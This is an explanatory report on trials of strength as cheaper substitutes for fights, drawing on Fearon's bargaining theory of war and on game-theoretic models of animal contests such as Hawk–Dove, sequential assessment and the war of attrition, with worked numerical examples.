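# Trials of strength as a cheap way to learn who would win a costly fight

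## Why rivals fight when a cheaper test might show who would win

A trial of strength is a contest that rivals hold to find out who would win a much more damaging fight. Stags roar at each other before they lock antlers, and armies have sometimes each sent out a champion while the other soldiers watched. Biologists, historians, economists and political scientists have studied such contests, and researchers have recently asked whether rival AI systems could settle disputes in the same way.

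Suppose two states go to war over a province and one ends up with two thirds of it. They could have drawn that border at the start and kept the soldiers, money and harvest they lost in the war. If rivals knew in advance how a fight would end, the expected loser could give up roughly what it stood to lose, and both would be better off than if they had fought. But they usually do not know, and fighting is the surest way to find out.

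The German sociologist Georg Simmel described a paradox in *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904). He wrote that "the exact knowledge of the comparative strength of the two parties" would prevent a struggle better than anything else, but that very often the parties can get this knowledge only by fighting. He limited the point to struggles that serve some further end, such as taking a possession or subduing an enemy, where a rival has every reason to drop the fight if another means works equally well. He saw no alternative for people who fight out of sheer love of fighting, since only the struggle satisfies them.

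Seven decades later the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey built a theory of war on much the same observation. His book *The Causes of War* (1973) drew on every international war since 1700, according to Kirkus Reviews (1973). "War is a dispute about the measurement of power", he wrote (transcribed on the blog wiser today, 2007). He argued that peace depends on how leaders think power is distributed, and that they have no objective gauge of it except at the end of a war. He compared diplomats to merchants haggling over a price. When both overrate their position, the lowest price one will take is above the highest price the other will pay, and the deal fails. War then corrects their estimates, and peace returns once the two sides roughly agree on their relative strength. Blainey concluded that a clear preponderance of power on one side favours peace more than an even balance does.

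If he is right, a trial of strength is useful because it can show which side is stronger without a war. But two governments that know war is costly, and know they disagree about who would win, have good reason to share what they know before fighting, and his thesis doesn't explain why they would fail to do so.

### Fearon's account and a worked example

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon set out to explain why rivals fight when both would do better to settle. He treats war as a costly lottery in which each side has some chance of winning everything and both bear the costs of fighting whatever happens. In his example, two people may divide $100 in any way they can agree on, or each may pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with even chances. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and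 $31 leaves both better off than a fight. These splits make up the settlement range, whose width equals the two costs added together. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev points out in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) that even a side that is certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on the winner.

So the costs of war always open a range of possible deals, and an explanation of war has to show why rational rivals miss it. Fearon finds three candidates:

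- Private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not, together with a motive to misrepresent it.
- Commitment problems, where both would accept a deal but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it.
- An indivisible stake, a prize that the rivals cannot share, so that a peaceful settlement must give it to one of them. Fearon thinks this the weakest of the three.

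Changing the chances in his example shows how private information can rule out any settlement both sides would accept. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a fight costs each side 20. Each side knows its own preparations best, so A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7. A expects 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 from fighting and will take no less in a settlement. B expects 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 and will likewise take no less. Together they demand 110 from a prize of 100, so no division can satisfy both.

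The general rule follows in two steps. Write V for the prize, c and d for the costs to A and B, and a and b for the chance of winning that each side assigns to itself. A demands at least aV − c, B demands at least bV − d, and a settlement exists only if the two demands fit inside the prize:

(aV − c) + (bV − d) ≤ V

Dividing by V and moving the costs to the other side gives

a + b ≤ 1 + (c + d)/V

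Peace is possible only if the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning sum to no more than 1 plus the joint cost of fighting divided by the value of the prize. Here the joint cost is 40 and the prize is worth 100, so the limit is 1.4. The rivals' estimates sum to 1.5, so peace is not possible.

Now suppose that A and B hold a trial of strength with mixed results, and that afterwards each puts its own chance of winning a fight at 0.6. Each side's demand falls to 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40.

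| | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimate of its own chance | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B's estimate of its own chance | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Least that A will accept | 60 | 40 |
| Least that B will accept | 50 | 40 |
| Sum of the two demands | 110 | 80 |
| Divisions both accept | none | 40 to 60 for A |

The rivals still disagree after this trial, since each puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and only one can win. They can still avoid a fight if the remaining disagreement is worth no more than the fight would cost. A smaller correction would have been enough. If B alone had lowered its estimate from 0.7 to 0.6, the demands would have added up to exactly 100.

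The rule also shows when trials are most useful. If a fight cost each side 25 or more, the original estimates would already have allowed a deal. If it cost each side only 5, the limit would drop to 1.1, and even two estimates of 0.6 would lead to a fight. Slantchev derives the same condition differently. He supposes that A may be strong or weak, and multiplies how far the rivals' beliefs about this differ by how much it matters to the outcome. Suppose A wins nine times in ten if strong and one time in ten if weak, and A is 87.5 per cent sure it is strong while B thinks this only 25 per cent likely. The product is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the amount by which the original estimates of 0.8 and 0.7 together exceed 1. A test is therefore more useful when a rival has an untested weapon that might prove decisive, because any disagreement about the weapon matters more to the outcome.

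### Stakes that the rivals cannot share

Some prizes cannot be divided. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia quarrelled in 1870, and Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, cite disputes over sacred places. The same arithmetic applies if the rivals draw lots for the prize. Each will accept a lottery only if it is worth at least as much as a fight. Before the trial, A needs at least a 60 per cent chance of winning the lottery and B at least 50 per cent, so no lottery can satisfy both. After the trial each needs only 40 per cent, so both will accept any lottery that gives A between 40 and 60 per cent, including a coin toss. Fearon reports that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts and so avoided wars among themselves.

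Unlike a division of the stakes, a lottery leaves the loser with nothing, even though its chances in a fight are unchanged. In the example, the loser still gives itself a 0.6 chance of winning, so a fight is worth 40 to it and honouring the toss is worth zero. Robert Powell (2006) therefore argued that indivisible stakes do not explain war on their own, and that the real obstacle is the sides' inability to commit to respecting the draw.

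### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

Both sides would gain by pooling what they know. Following the economist John Harsanyi, Fearon reasons that two fully rational rivals with the same information must reach the same estimate of who would win, so a lasting disagreement implies that at least one of them is withholding information. Blainey instead blamed over-confidence on national moods and the evasion of reality. Fearon accepts that such moods exist but does not count them as a rational explanation.

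Talk is unreliable because a weak side gains by sounding strong. If A would demand less whenever B announced that it was ready to fight, B would make the announcement whether or not it was true, and A, knowing this, would ignore it. Fearon shows that costless statements do not change the risk of war in his bargaining model. In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted the warning.

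A demonstration that takes effort or risk is more convincing than a claim, because a weak side cannot easily copy it. This is the argument for a trial of strength, whose result depends on what the contestants can do, whatever they have claimed. But a strong side may have its own reasons to refuse. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at even, provided that it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians supposed, but Fearon argues that it could not have used this knowledge to bargain, since the Russians had no reason to believe its announcements.

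Slantchev gives a sharper example from Korea in 1950. American planners looked for signs that China would intervene, found none, and sent their forces north, where they met more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers who had moved in secret, marching at night. If China had revealed these troops, the Americans might have stopped, but they might also have bombed the troops, which China could not protect from the air. A side has the same reason to avoid any trial that would reveal how it fights as well as how strong it is.

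A successful trial could still achieve a lot. Rivals may have private information about their strength or about how much they mind the cost of fighting. Biologists draw the same distinction between an animal's resource-holding potential, which is its ability to win an all-out fight, and its desire for the prize. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) works out what any bargaining procedure could do in each case, provided either side can always resort to force. If the rivals agree on each side's chances of winning and only the costs are private, some procedure guarantees peace. If the value of war is uncertain in general, none does. If only strength is uncertain, the answer depends on the total cost of war and on whether outsiders will subsidise a settlement.

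Baliga and Sjöström describe how a mediator can settle a dispute when both sides agree on their relative strength, by proposing to divide the prize in proportion to it. If both agree that A would win with probability 0.6, A gets 60% of the prize and B gets 40%. Each receives what it would have won on average, without the costs of fighting. This is true however high or low those costs are, so neither side gains by lying about them. A trial that made relative strength clear to both sides would therefore provide a sure peaceful solution to a dispute that may otherwise have none.

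A trial of strength would not help with disputes that don't arise from disagreement about strength. Fearon stresses that war can break out between rivals who agree about their strength, if one underrates how much the other cares about the stake. Commitment problems can also lead to war even when both sides know their relative strength exactly. A state that expects its neighbour to outgrow it may attack now because it knows it is stronger today, and a trial that confirmed its lead could make the attack more tempting.

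### Informative and binding trials

Trials of strength work in two ways, and the evidence for one does not apply to the other. An informative trial only changes what the rivals believe, and they then choose whether to concede, bargain or fight. A binding trial settles the dispute because both sides agreed beforehand that the winner would take the prize.

In the example, A and B cannot agree on a division before any trial. But suppose both think a certain contest would go the same way as the full fight. A then expects to win it with a probability of 0.8, so a binding trial is worth 80 to A, minus the cost of the trial. It is worth 70 to B, minus the cost. Fighting is worth only 60 to A and 50 to B, so both would agree to any binding trial that costs each of them less than 20. The over-confidence that kept them from agreeing on a division does not keep them from agreeing to the trial, because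 each expects to win it. The difficulty comes after the result, when the loser has to hand over a prize it could still fight for.

An informative trial requires no promise from the rivals, but it can work only by changing their beliefs. The loser will walk away with nothing only if it comes to think that a fight is worth less than nothing to it. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 20, its estimate of its own chance of winning must fall below 0.2. A milder result can still lead the rivals to divide the prize, as it did when both estimates fell to 0.6, but it will not make a rival give up a stake that cannot be shared.

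### What a trial must do to replace a fight

Any trial of strength, whether between beetles, knights or computer programs, must therefore predict who would win the fight, do the rivals much less harm than the fight would, and leave the loser preferring to concede rather than fight.

Predicting the winner of a fight from a contest is hard because a fight draws on more than the skill that the contest displays. A review essay published by the Hoover Institution lists the seven factors that Blainey thought governed leaders' estimates of their strength. They include military power, the likely conduct of outside nations, unity at home, the ability to pay for a long war and the personalities of the leaders. A duel between two champions tests very little of this. A trial can also predict well for one kind of fight and badly for another, so people can judge its accuracy only from cases where they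 can compare its result with the fight that followed, or with some other measure of who would have won.

How much a trial is worth depends on how often it leads to a settlement. A settlement saves A and B 40 between them. If a trial leads to a settlement only half the time, and they fight otherwise, it saves them 20 on average, so it is worth holding only if it costs them less than 20 in total.

Whether losers concede is the hardest condition to check from historical cases. Many disputes end peacefully without any trial, so a peaceful ending after a trial proves little by itself. Erik Gartzke made a related point against Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance partly determines which disputes turn violent. Better evidence comes from losers who gave way even though they could have fought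 on and the prize was still worth fighting for.

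## Game models of animal fights as mutual measurement

Animals cannot agree beforehand to respect the result of a contest, and no third party enforces it. A trial of strength therefore gives them information without binding them, and the loser withdraws only if withdrawing serves it better than fighting on. Yet most fights between members of the same species end without serious injury. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank.

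In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to show that restraint in fights can benefit the individual animal. Biologists had long explained this restraint as a benefit to the species, which would suffer if its members regularly maimed each other. But natural selection acts mostly on individuals, so a buck that won more mates by striking foul blows would leave more offspring, even if this harmed the species.

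### Retaliators, hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between two equally able rivals that took turns to move. On each move an animal could use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat and end the contest. Each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then retreated. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and lost 2 for a scratch. If it came out of a short contest without serious injury, it also gained up to 20 points for the time it saved. There was no penalty for retreating unhurt. They ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies, and the table gives each strategy's average scores in two kinds of population.

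| Strategy | Rule | Score among hawks | Score among retaliators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Never uses dangerous tactics and flees if attacked | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | Always uses dangerous tactics until injured or victorious | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | Attacks, but backs down if the opponent fights back twice | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | Fights conventionally unless attacked, then fights back | −22.3 | 29.0 |
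| Prober-retaliator | Like a retaliator, but occasionally tries an attack | −20.1 | 26.9 |

The aim was to find an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly the whole population follows it. Hawk is not stable, because a mouse that runs away from hawks does much better than hawks do against each other. Retaliator is stable, because a hawk among retaliators keeps getting hurt. Mice do as well as retaliators in a population of retaliators, because the two never attack one another and so behave identically. If mice drift above about 7 per cent of the population, prober-retaliators gain an advantage by exploiting them.

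The retaliator keeps fights harmless by deterrence. Leimar and McNamara (2023, *Game theory in biology*) trace the idea to Cold War theories of how threats of retaliation prevent war, a subject on which Price had once contracted to write a book. They add that other researchers soon questioned the numbers behind the retaliator's stability. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976, *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*) also acknowledge that, with the same strategies, a mixture of hawks and bullies is stable too, and say that a species' ancestral behaviour decides which of the two outcomes evolves.

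Maynard Smith and Parker also set out a simpler game, now called Hawk–Dove. Each animal either escalates and fights until it wins or is injured, or displays and retreats if its opponent escalates. Winning adds V to an animal's payoff, and injury subtracts D.

| | Opponent escalates | Opponent displays |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate (hawk) | (V − D)/2 | V |
| Display (dove) | 0 | V/2 |

If the prize is worth more than an injury costs, escalating is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and every animal fights. With V = 140 and D = 100, two hawks average 20 each, where two doves would have averaged 70. If an injury costs more than the prize is worth, neither pure strategy is stable. The stable outcome is to escalate with probability P, chosen so that escalating and displaying pay equally:

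P(V − D)/2 + (1 − P)V = (1 − P)V/2, which gives P = V/D

If the contested resource is worth V = 60 and injury lowers the loser's payoff by D = 100, each animal escalates 60 per cent of the time, and 36 per cent of meetings turn into dangerous fights. The average payoff is 12, compared with 30 if all animals displayed. More severe injuries make fights rarer in this game but do not eliminate them.

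### Rivals of unequal strength

A trial between two equally good fighters could reveal no difference in strength. The British biologist Geoffrey Parker had instead started from the assumption that rivals are unequal. He had watched male dung flies fighting over females on cattle droppings, where one male was usually larger than the other or already held the female. In *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* he recalls that he had drafted a theory of contests between unequal rivals before he read Maynard Smith and Price's paper, and that news of the paper depressed him until he noticed that its emphasis was different.

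Parker introduced the term resource-holding potential (RHP) in his 1974 theory to mean fighting ability, as distinct from how much an animal values the prize. In *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, Parker (2019) still counts four quantities that may matter in any contest between two animals: each animal's RHP and the resource's value to each.

According to Leimar and McNamara, Parker accepted that animals retaliate, but argued that the conventional phase of a contest, such as the pushing match between stags, evolves into a way of assessing which rival would win a dangerous fight. Some contests would still turn dangerous, mainly when the rivals were too evenly matched for pushing to reveal a clear advantage. Maynard Smith and Price had mentioned such assessment in passing, but left it out of their simulation. They thought that in most species an animal good at conventional fighting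 would also be good at dangerous fighting, so an outmatched animal could often retreat before either attacked.

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, distinguished two kinds of harmless contest. The larger, stronger and healthier animal wins a "tournament", such as antler wrestling, while a "display" provides little or no information about who would win an escalated fight. In this report, a trial of strength is a tournament.

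In 1976 Maynard Smith and Parker showed that when two unequal rivals can both see who is stronger, the common-sense stable outcome is for the weaker to retreat at once. In some cases it is also stable in theory for the stronger to retreat, though they gave reasons why this paradoxical outcome is unlikely in nature. Fights escalate when the animals have imperfect information about the difference between them. Two decades later Fearon similarly named private information as a cause of war between states.

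### The sequential assessment model

In 1983 the Swedish biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modeled how an animal gathers information during a contest, which Parker had not specified. Their sequential assessment model treats each exchange in a fight as a noisy measurement of relative strength. They extended it in 1987 to prizes of varying value and in 1990 to dangerous fights.

Let A and B stand for the fighting abilities of two rivals. Their relative strength, from A's side, is the logarithm of the ratio:

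θ = ln(A/B)

The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical. If the rivals are equal, θ is 0. If A is twice as strong as B, θ is 0.69, and if A is half as strong, θ is −0.69. Measured from B's side, θ has the opposite sign.

A does not know θ. In each exchange, for instance one push with the antlers, it receives an observation

x = θ + z

where z is a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A single push may mislead because one animal slipped or stood uphill. The animal's best guide is the running average of its observations. After n exchanges the average is still centred on θ, and its typical error, the standard error, has shrunk to σ/√n. B forms its own average from its own observations, with different errors, so both animals may for a while have grounds to think themselves the stronger.

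Each exchange also takes energy or time from each animal or puts it at risk, a loss written as c. The animal therefore has to weigh a more accurate estimate against this loss. Its strategy sets a threshold S for each number of exchanges. It stays while its average is above the threshold for that number and gives up when the average falls below it.

An animal that gives up gets nothing more from the contest and pays nothing more. If it stays, it has some chance P that its opponent will give up first, and it must expect to go through some number M of further exchanges. Staying is worth

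PV − cM

and the threshold lies where this is zero. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each exchange costs 2 and the animal can expect eight more exchanges. If its observations so far imply a 30 per cent chance of winning, staying is worth 30 − 16 = 14, and it should stay. If they imply a 10 per cent chance, staying is worth 10 − 16 = −6, and it should leave.

P and M depend on when the opponent will give up, so the problem belongs to game theory. The solution is a list of thresholds that is the best reply to an opponent using the same list. Animals that gave up too early or too late left fewer offspring, so selection shaped their tendency to persist without their needing to calculate any of this.

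The threshold starts far below zero and rises towards it as the contest goes on. After one exchange, a bad observation could easily be an error, so only a very bad one justifies leaving. After thirty exchanges, the average is reliable, so even a small disadvantage is probably real.

### A worked example

Suppose the observation error σ is 0.5 per exchange, and take as a yardstick the point at which the average is expected to lie two standard errors from a tie. The actual thresholds depend on the prize and the costs, but the yardstick shows how quickly evidence builds up. It requires θ = 2σ/√n, so the number of exchanges is

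n = (2σ/θ)²

With σ = 0.5, n is 1/θ². If one rival is twice as strong as the other, θ is 0.69 and n is about 2. If it is 1.2 times as strong, θ is 0.18 and n is about 30. The last column of the table gives the chance that an animal's average points to the stronger rival after four exchanges.

| Strength ratio | θ | Exchanges to reach two standard errors | Correct after four exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
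| 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 99.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 6 | 95% |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 30 | 77% |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 420 | 58% |

A single contest can run shorter or longer than these figures. For example, an animal half as strong as its opponent might give up once its average observation is two standard errors below zero. If its first observation is −0.3, it stays, because the standard error is 0.5 and the cut-off is −1.0. If the second is −1.2, the average falls to −0.75. The standard error is now 0.35, which raises the cut-off to −0.71, so the animal leaves. With different observations, it might have stayed until the fourth or fifth exchange.

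The number of exchanges needed grows with the square of the error. If σ were 1 instead of 0.5, the closely matched pair, with a ratio of 1.2, would need about 120 exchanges and the lopsided pair about 8. A trial that measures strength half as precisely is therefore better only if each exchange reduces the animals' fitness by less than a quarter as much.

### Why the weaker side leaves without being forced

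In this model, the contest goes on until one rival reaches the point, described in the previous section, at which it expects to lose more by staying than it could gain. That rival then leaves in its own interest, so the winner does not need a promise from it or have to punish it for breaking one.

The stronger animal continues because its observations suggest that it is stronger, which makes staying worth more to it than leaving. It therefore doesn't need to commit in advance to continuing, and the weaker animal cannot expect it to give up soon. Each animal's behaviour is the best reply to the other's, even when the measurement goes wrong. If a run of misleading observations convinces the stronger animal that it is weaker, it leaves by choice, and the weaker one keeps the prize.

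A losing animal can retreat because it usually has something to go back to. Maynard Smith and Price gave an animal that retreated unhurt a score of zero and an injured one −100, reasoning that a male generally has more than one chance to mate. An animal with no second chance would have less reason to leave.

*Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) models pairs of animals that meet repeatedly without knowing each other's RHP at first. In the most successful strategies, the animals assessed each other for a limited period, then avoided fights and kept a stable dominance order for a longer one. How long they assessed each other depended on how costly fights were and how much the two differed in strength.

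The result also has to be hard to fake. Leimar and McNamara consider it well established that some displays, such as the roaring of red deer, reveal size or strength reliably, because a weak animal could not produce them or would lose more than it gained by doing so. Signals of determination are more doubtful, and biologists still disagree about whether they can be stable. Maynard Smith pointed out that if rivals announced how long they would persist and the one with the lower figure withdrew, the only rational announcement would be "for ever". Enquist later argued that bluffing about motivation can be a losing strategy, since a half-hearted animal that signals great determination may be attacked by a determined one.

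Measuring an opponent may also help the opponent. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap (2014), in *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests*, model animals that are either weak or strong, know their own type and can spend effort on finding out the other's. If half the population is weak, for example, an animal that makes no effort recognises a weak opponent only half the time. One unit of effective effort raises this to about 82 per cent, and further effort adds less and less. They distinguish looking at an opponent, which reveals nothing about the observer, from a tug of war, which informs both sides. In a tug of war a weak animal learns about its rival but reveals its own weakness, so it may do better to avoid the test. China faced a similar choice in 1950 over whether to reveal its hidden troops in Korea.

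### Predictions about length, cost and phases

In this model, fights between close rivals should last longest, because a small θ takes many observations to detect. They should also cause the greatest fitness loss, because each exchange adds to it. The stronger animal should win more reliably as the gap widens. A more valuable prize should lengthen fights, because a larger V makes a small chance of winning worth pursuing. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) reported compatible results from an earlier model: selection favours short contests when the fitness loss from fighting is high relative to the prize, when each round is very informative and when the rivals differ widely in ability.

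So a trial of strength takes the fewest exchanges when its result is most obvious. This is a problem because close rivals are most likely to disagree about who would win. If a dangerous fight reduces fitness as much as 100 exchanges do, a pair with a ratio of 1.2 can avoid about 70 per cent of that loss by measuring each other first. A pair with a ratio of 1.05 would lose more than four times as much fitness as in the fight before the evidence became clear.

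Many fights go through phases, as when a stag roars, then walks alongside its rival, then fights with its antlers. To explain these phases, Enquist and Leimar extended the model to contests with several kinds of behaviour that differ in how much energy and risk they involve and in how much they reveal about the rivals' relative fighting ability. In this version, fights begin with displays that involve less energy and risk but reveal less. Longer fights, which occur between similar rivals, go on to more demanding behaviour that reveals more.

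Animals might not just repeat a low-risk display, partly because repetition cannot always show who would win a fight. Suppose a display reveals size, and size predicts fighting ability only roughly, with an error of 0.3 on the θ scale. Repeating the display averages out the random error in judging size, but the 0.3 remains because a big animal may be a poor fighter. Rivals whose strengths differ by a ratio of 2 (θ = 0.69) can settle the contest on size alone, but rivals with a ratio of 1.2 (θ = 0.18) cannot, however long they display, and have to move to something closer to fighting.

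The model predicts that intensity stays the same within a phase, because each repetition is another measurement of the same kind, and rises when the rivals move to the next phase. The gap in strength should affect how far they go before one gives up. *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests* reported a similar pattern in fish. Closely matched pairs fought longer in total, but the length of each completed phase did not depend on the weight ratio. Leimar and McNamara caution that some species have no clear phases and that theorists have not settled when and why phases should appear.

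### Models in which the loser does not judge its opponent

A fight can also go to the stronger animal although neither has measured the other. In the war of attrition, which Maynard Smith and Price introduced for animals that cannot injure each other, victory goes to the one that persists longer. Each animal sets the price x it is willing to pay, in time and energy, and both pay until the one with the lower limit leaves. No fixed limit is stable, because an animal with a slightly higher one would always win. The stable outcome is a random limit that follows the distribution

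p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V)

At equilibrium in the war of attrition, each animal sets a random limit on how much it will spend, and these limits average V, the value of the prize. The contest ends at the lower of the two limits, which averages V/2, and both animals spend that amount. Each wins half the time, so its average gain is V/2 − V/2 = 0, and together the two rivals spend the whole value of the prize on average.

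Maynard Smith remarked that rational beings in this position would agree to toss a coin, with the loser retreating at once. Animals could reach the same result by using any difference both can see, such as which of them arrived first. If every member of a population persists when it arrives first and retreats when it arrives second, no individual gains by doing otherwise, even if arriving first has no bearing on who would win a fight. The animals then settle the contest with little effort or risk, but without measuring each other.

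Payne and Pagel's energetic war of attrition (1996) replaces time with energy. Rivals may differ in how much energy they can spend and how fast they use it. An animal with 12 units to spend that uses 1 unit a minute gives up after 12 minutes, whoever its opponent is. This is self-assessment, in which an animal fights to its own limit without judging its opponent. *Gradually escalating fights and displays* (Payne 1998) introduced the cumulative assessment model, in which the opponent can add to these losses by inflicting damage. If the opponent adds half a unit a minute, the same animal leaves after 8 minutes, and if it adds 2 units a minute, after 4. A stronger opponent drives the animal off sooner, but the animal still responds only to its own losses.

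*Why do animals repeat displays?* draws a related distinction between three ways an animal might judge its opponent's displays. If it goes by the average of all the displays so far, as in the sequential assessment model, the opponent repeats them to make the estimate more accurate. If it goes by the single most impressive display, the opponent repeats the display to do better than before. If it goes by the running total, every repetition adds to the sum.

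These differences are hard for an observer to see. *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests* (Briffa and Elwood, 2009) compares what the models predict about the length and shape of fights.

| | Sequential assessment | Energetic war of attrition | Cumulative assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the loser leaves | Judges itself weaker | Cost of its own actions reaches its limit | Own costs plus damage from the opponent reach its limit |
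| With a stronger loser, fights last | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| With a stronger winner, fights last | Less long | Longer | Less long |
| Intensity within a phase | Constant | Constant, rising or falling | Constant, rising or falling |

Biologists once took short fights between unequal animals as proof of mutual assessment, in which an animal decides when to give up by comparing its own fighting ability with its opponent's. Taylor and Elwood showed in 2003 that these fights can be short without any such comparison, because when the gap between rivals is large, the loser is usually weak and reaches its own limit quickly. They proposed looking at winners and losers separately, since in a pure test of endurance a stronger winner should not shorten the fight. But Briffa and Elwood point out that cumulative assessment produces the same pattern as mutual assessment, because a strong winner does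 more damage. Researchers therefore also need to watch how the fight changes from moment to moment. For example, falling intensity within a phase counts against sequential assessment.

Enquist and Leimar's sequential assessment model assumes that animals observe the difference in strength directly. Critics object that in many contests an animal may learn more about its own condition, or its opponent's, than about the difference between them. Haluts, Jordan and Gov (2023), in *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics*, add that researchers can rarely measure fighting ability (RHP) directly and that experiments seldom give more than anecdotal support for one class of model over another. Their alternative model describes how animals approach and retreat, and its equations can represent either self-assessment or mutual assessment, depending on the settings.

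How animals decide to give up affects whether a trial of strength can spare the loser a fight. In a war of attrition, the loser persists until it reaches its own limit, so the contest has not spared it the fight. Only mutual assessment allows a weaker rival to leave early because it has learned that it would lose. *Chapter 11 Summary*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, suggests that the models may apply to different stages, with mutual assessment at the start of fights in most species and cumulative assessment once some of them come to blows.

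### When the loser has no future worth saving

In all these models the loser can go on living after it gives up, and this affects which strategy is best. Maynard Smith and Price considered a species whose members fight a single battle on which all their reproduction depends. They set the penalty for retreating at −100, the same as for serious injury, and concluded that the best strategy would then be Hawk.

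In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Enquist and Leimar used a sequential assessment game in which a fight ends when one contestant gives up or dies. They found that the balance between the value of the prize and the value of the future is an important influence on how animals fight.

A stripped-down version without repeated measurements shows why. Let V be the value of the prize, and F the value of everything an animal can expect later in life if it leaves unhurt. Suppose a fight ends with one rival dead and the animal's chance of winning is p. Fighting is worth p(V + F), because the winner gets both the prize and its future. Leaving is worth F. The animal should therefore leave if

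p < F/(V + F)

| Value of the future | Leaves if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| Nine times the prize | 90% |
| Equal to the prize | 50% |
| One ninth of the prize | 10% |
| Nothing | Never leaves |

If an animal's future is worth nine times the prize, it risks its life only when it is almost certain to win, so two well-informed rivals never fight to the death. If the future is worth one ninth of the prize, a rival with a 30 per cent chance of winning should fight, and so should its opponent with 70 per cent. They would fight to the death even if both knew these odds exactly. A trial of strength can prevent the fight only by showing that one side's chance is below 10 per cent. When the future is worth nothing, no trial result can prevent the fight, because even a tiny chance of winning is better than leaving with nothing.

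The animals fight in the middle cases partly because they can't share the prize. If they could, both would prefer some division to fighting whenever F was above zero, because a fight destroys the loser's future, which is worth F. Settling would avoid only that loss, so the range of divisions that both preferred would have width F.

Moore (2008) cites Enquist and Leimar for the prediction that animals evolve strategies that don't involve assessing the opponent when they risk heavy losses for a prize that matters greatly to their future reproduction. Leimar and McNamara use fatal fighting to correct the paper that started the field. They argue that whether fights stay limited depends far more on an animal's prospects beyond the present contest than on the threat of retaliation. The extreme case is newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit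 the colony.

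## Bargaining models of agreeing to a trial and honouring its result

After each exchange in a fight, an animal can only stay or leave. Human rivals can also divide the prize, so they can stop testing each other before either is sure it is weaker. They can also choose whether to hold a trial, what it should consist of and what should follow from the result. Bargaining theory deals with these choices, including those of a side that wants to conceal information.

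### A trial made up of noisy bouts

Two rivals again contest a prize of 100, and each would lose 20 in a fight. A gives itself a 0.8 probability of being the stronger side, and B gives itself 0.7. This time the stronger side would certainly win a fight, so the rivals disagree only about which of them is stronger. Instead of fighting, they hold a series of small bouts. The stronger side wins each bout only 60 per cent of the time, and both rivals know this.

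Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that A is stronger are the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it is not. A wins a bout with probability 0.6 if A is stronger and 0.4 if B is, so each win for A multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5. A win and a loss cancel out, so the final odds depend only on the starting odds and on A's wins minus its losses.

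A starts with odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in its own favour, while B puts the odds on A at 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. If A leads by n bouts, the odds are

4 × 1.5ⁿ for A, and 0.43 × 1.5ⁿ for B

and odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o). The rivals can settle once their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1.4, the limit for a fight that costs the pair 40 per cent of the prize.

| Lead | A's estimate that A is stronger | B's estimate that B is stronger | Sum |
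|---|---|---|---|
| A by 3 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| A by 2 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 1.41 |
| A by 1 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| Level | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| B by 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.51 |
| B by 2 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.48 |
| B by 3 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.43 |
| B by 4 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1.36 |

A settlement therefore becomes possible when A leads by three bouts or B leads by four. B needs the larger lead because A was more confident at the start. If B wins the first bout, the disagreement grows slightly, since B's confidence rises by more than A's falls. When A leads by three, A will accept no less than 73 and B no less than 21, so they can agree on any division that gives A between 73 and 79. When B leads by four, they can agree on any division that gives A between 24 and 28.

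Suppose that B is in fact the stronger. A then wins each bout with probability 0.4, and the chance that it gets three ahead before it falls four behind comes from the formula for a gambler who plays until he reaches a target or goes broke:

(1.5⁴ − 1)/(1.5⁷ − 1) = 4.06/16.09 = 0.253

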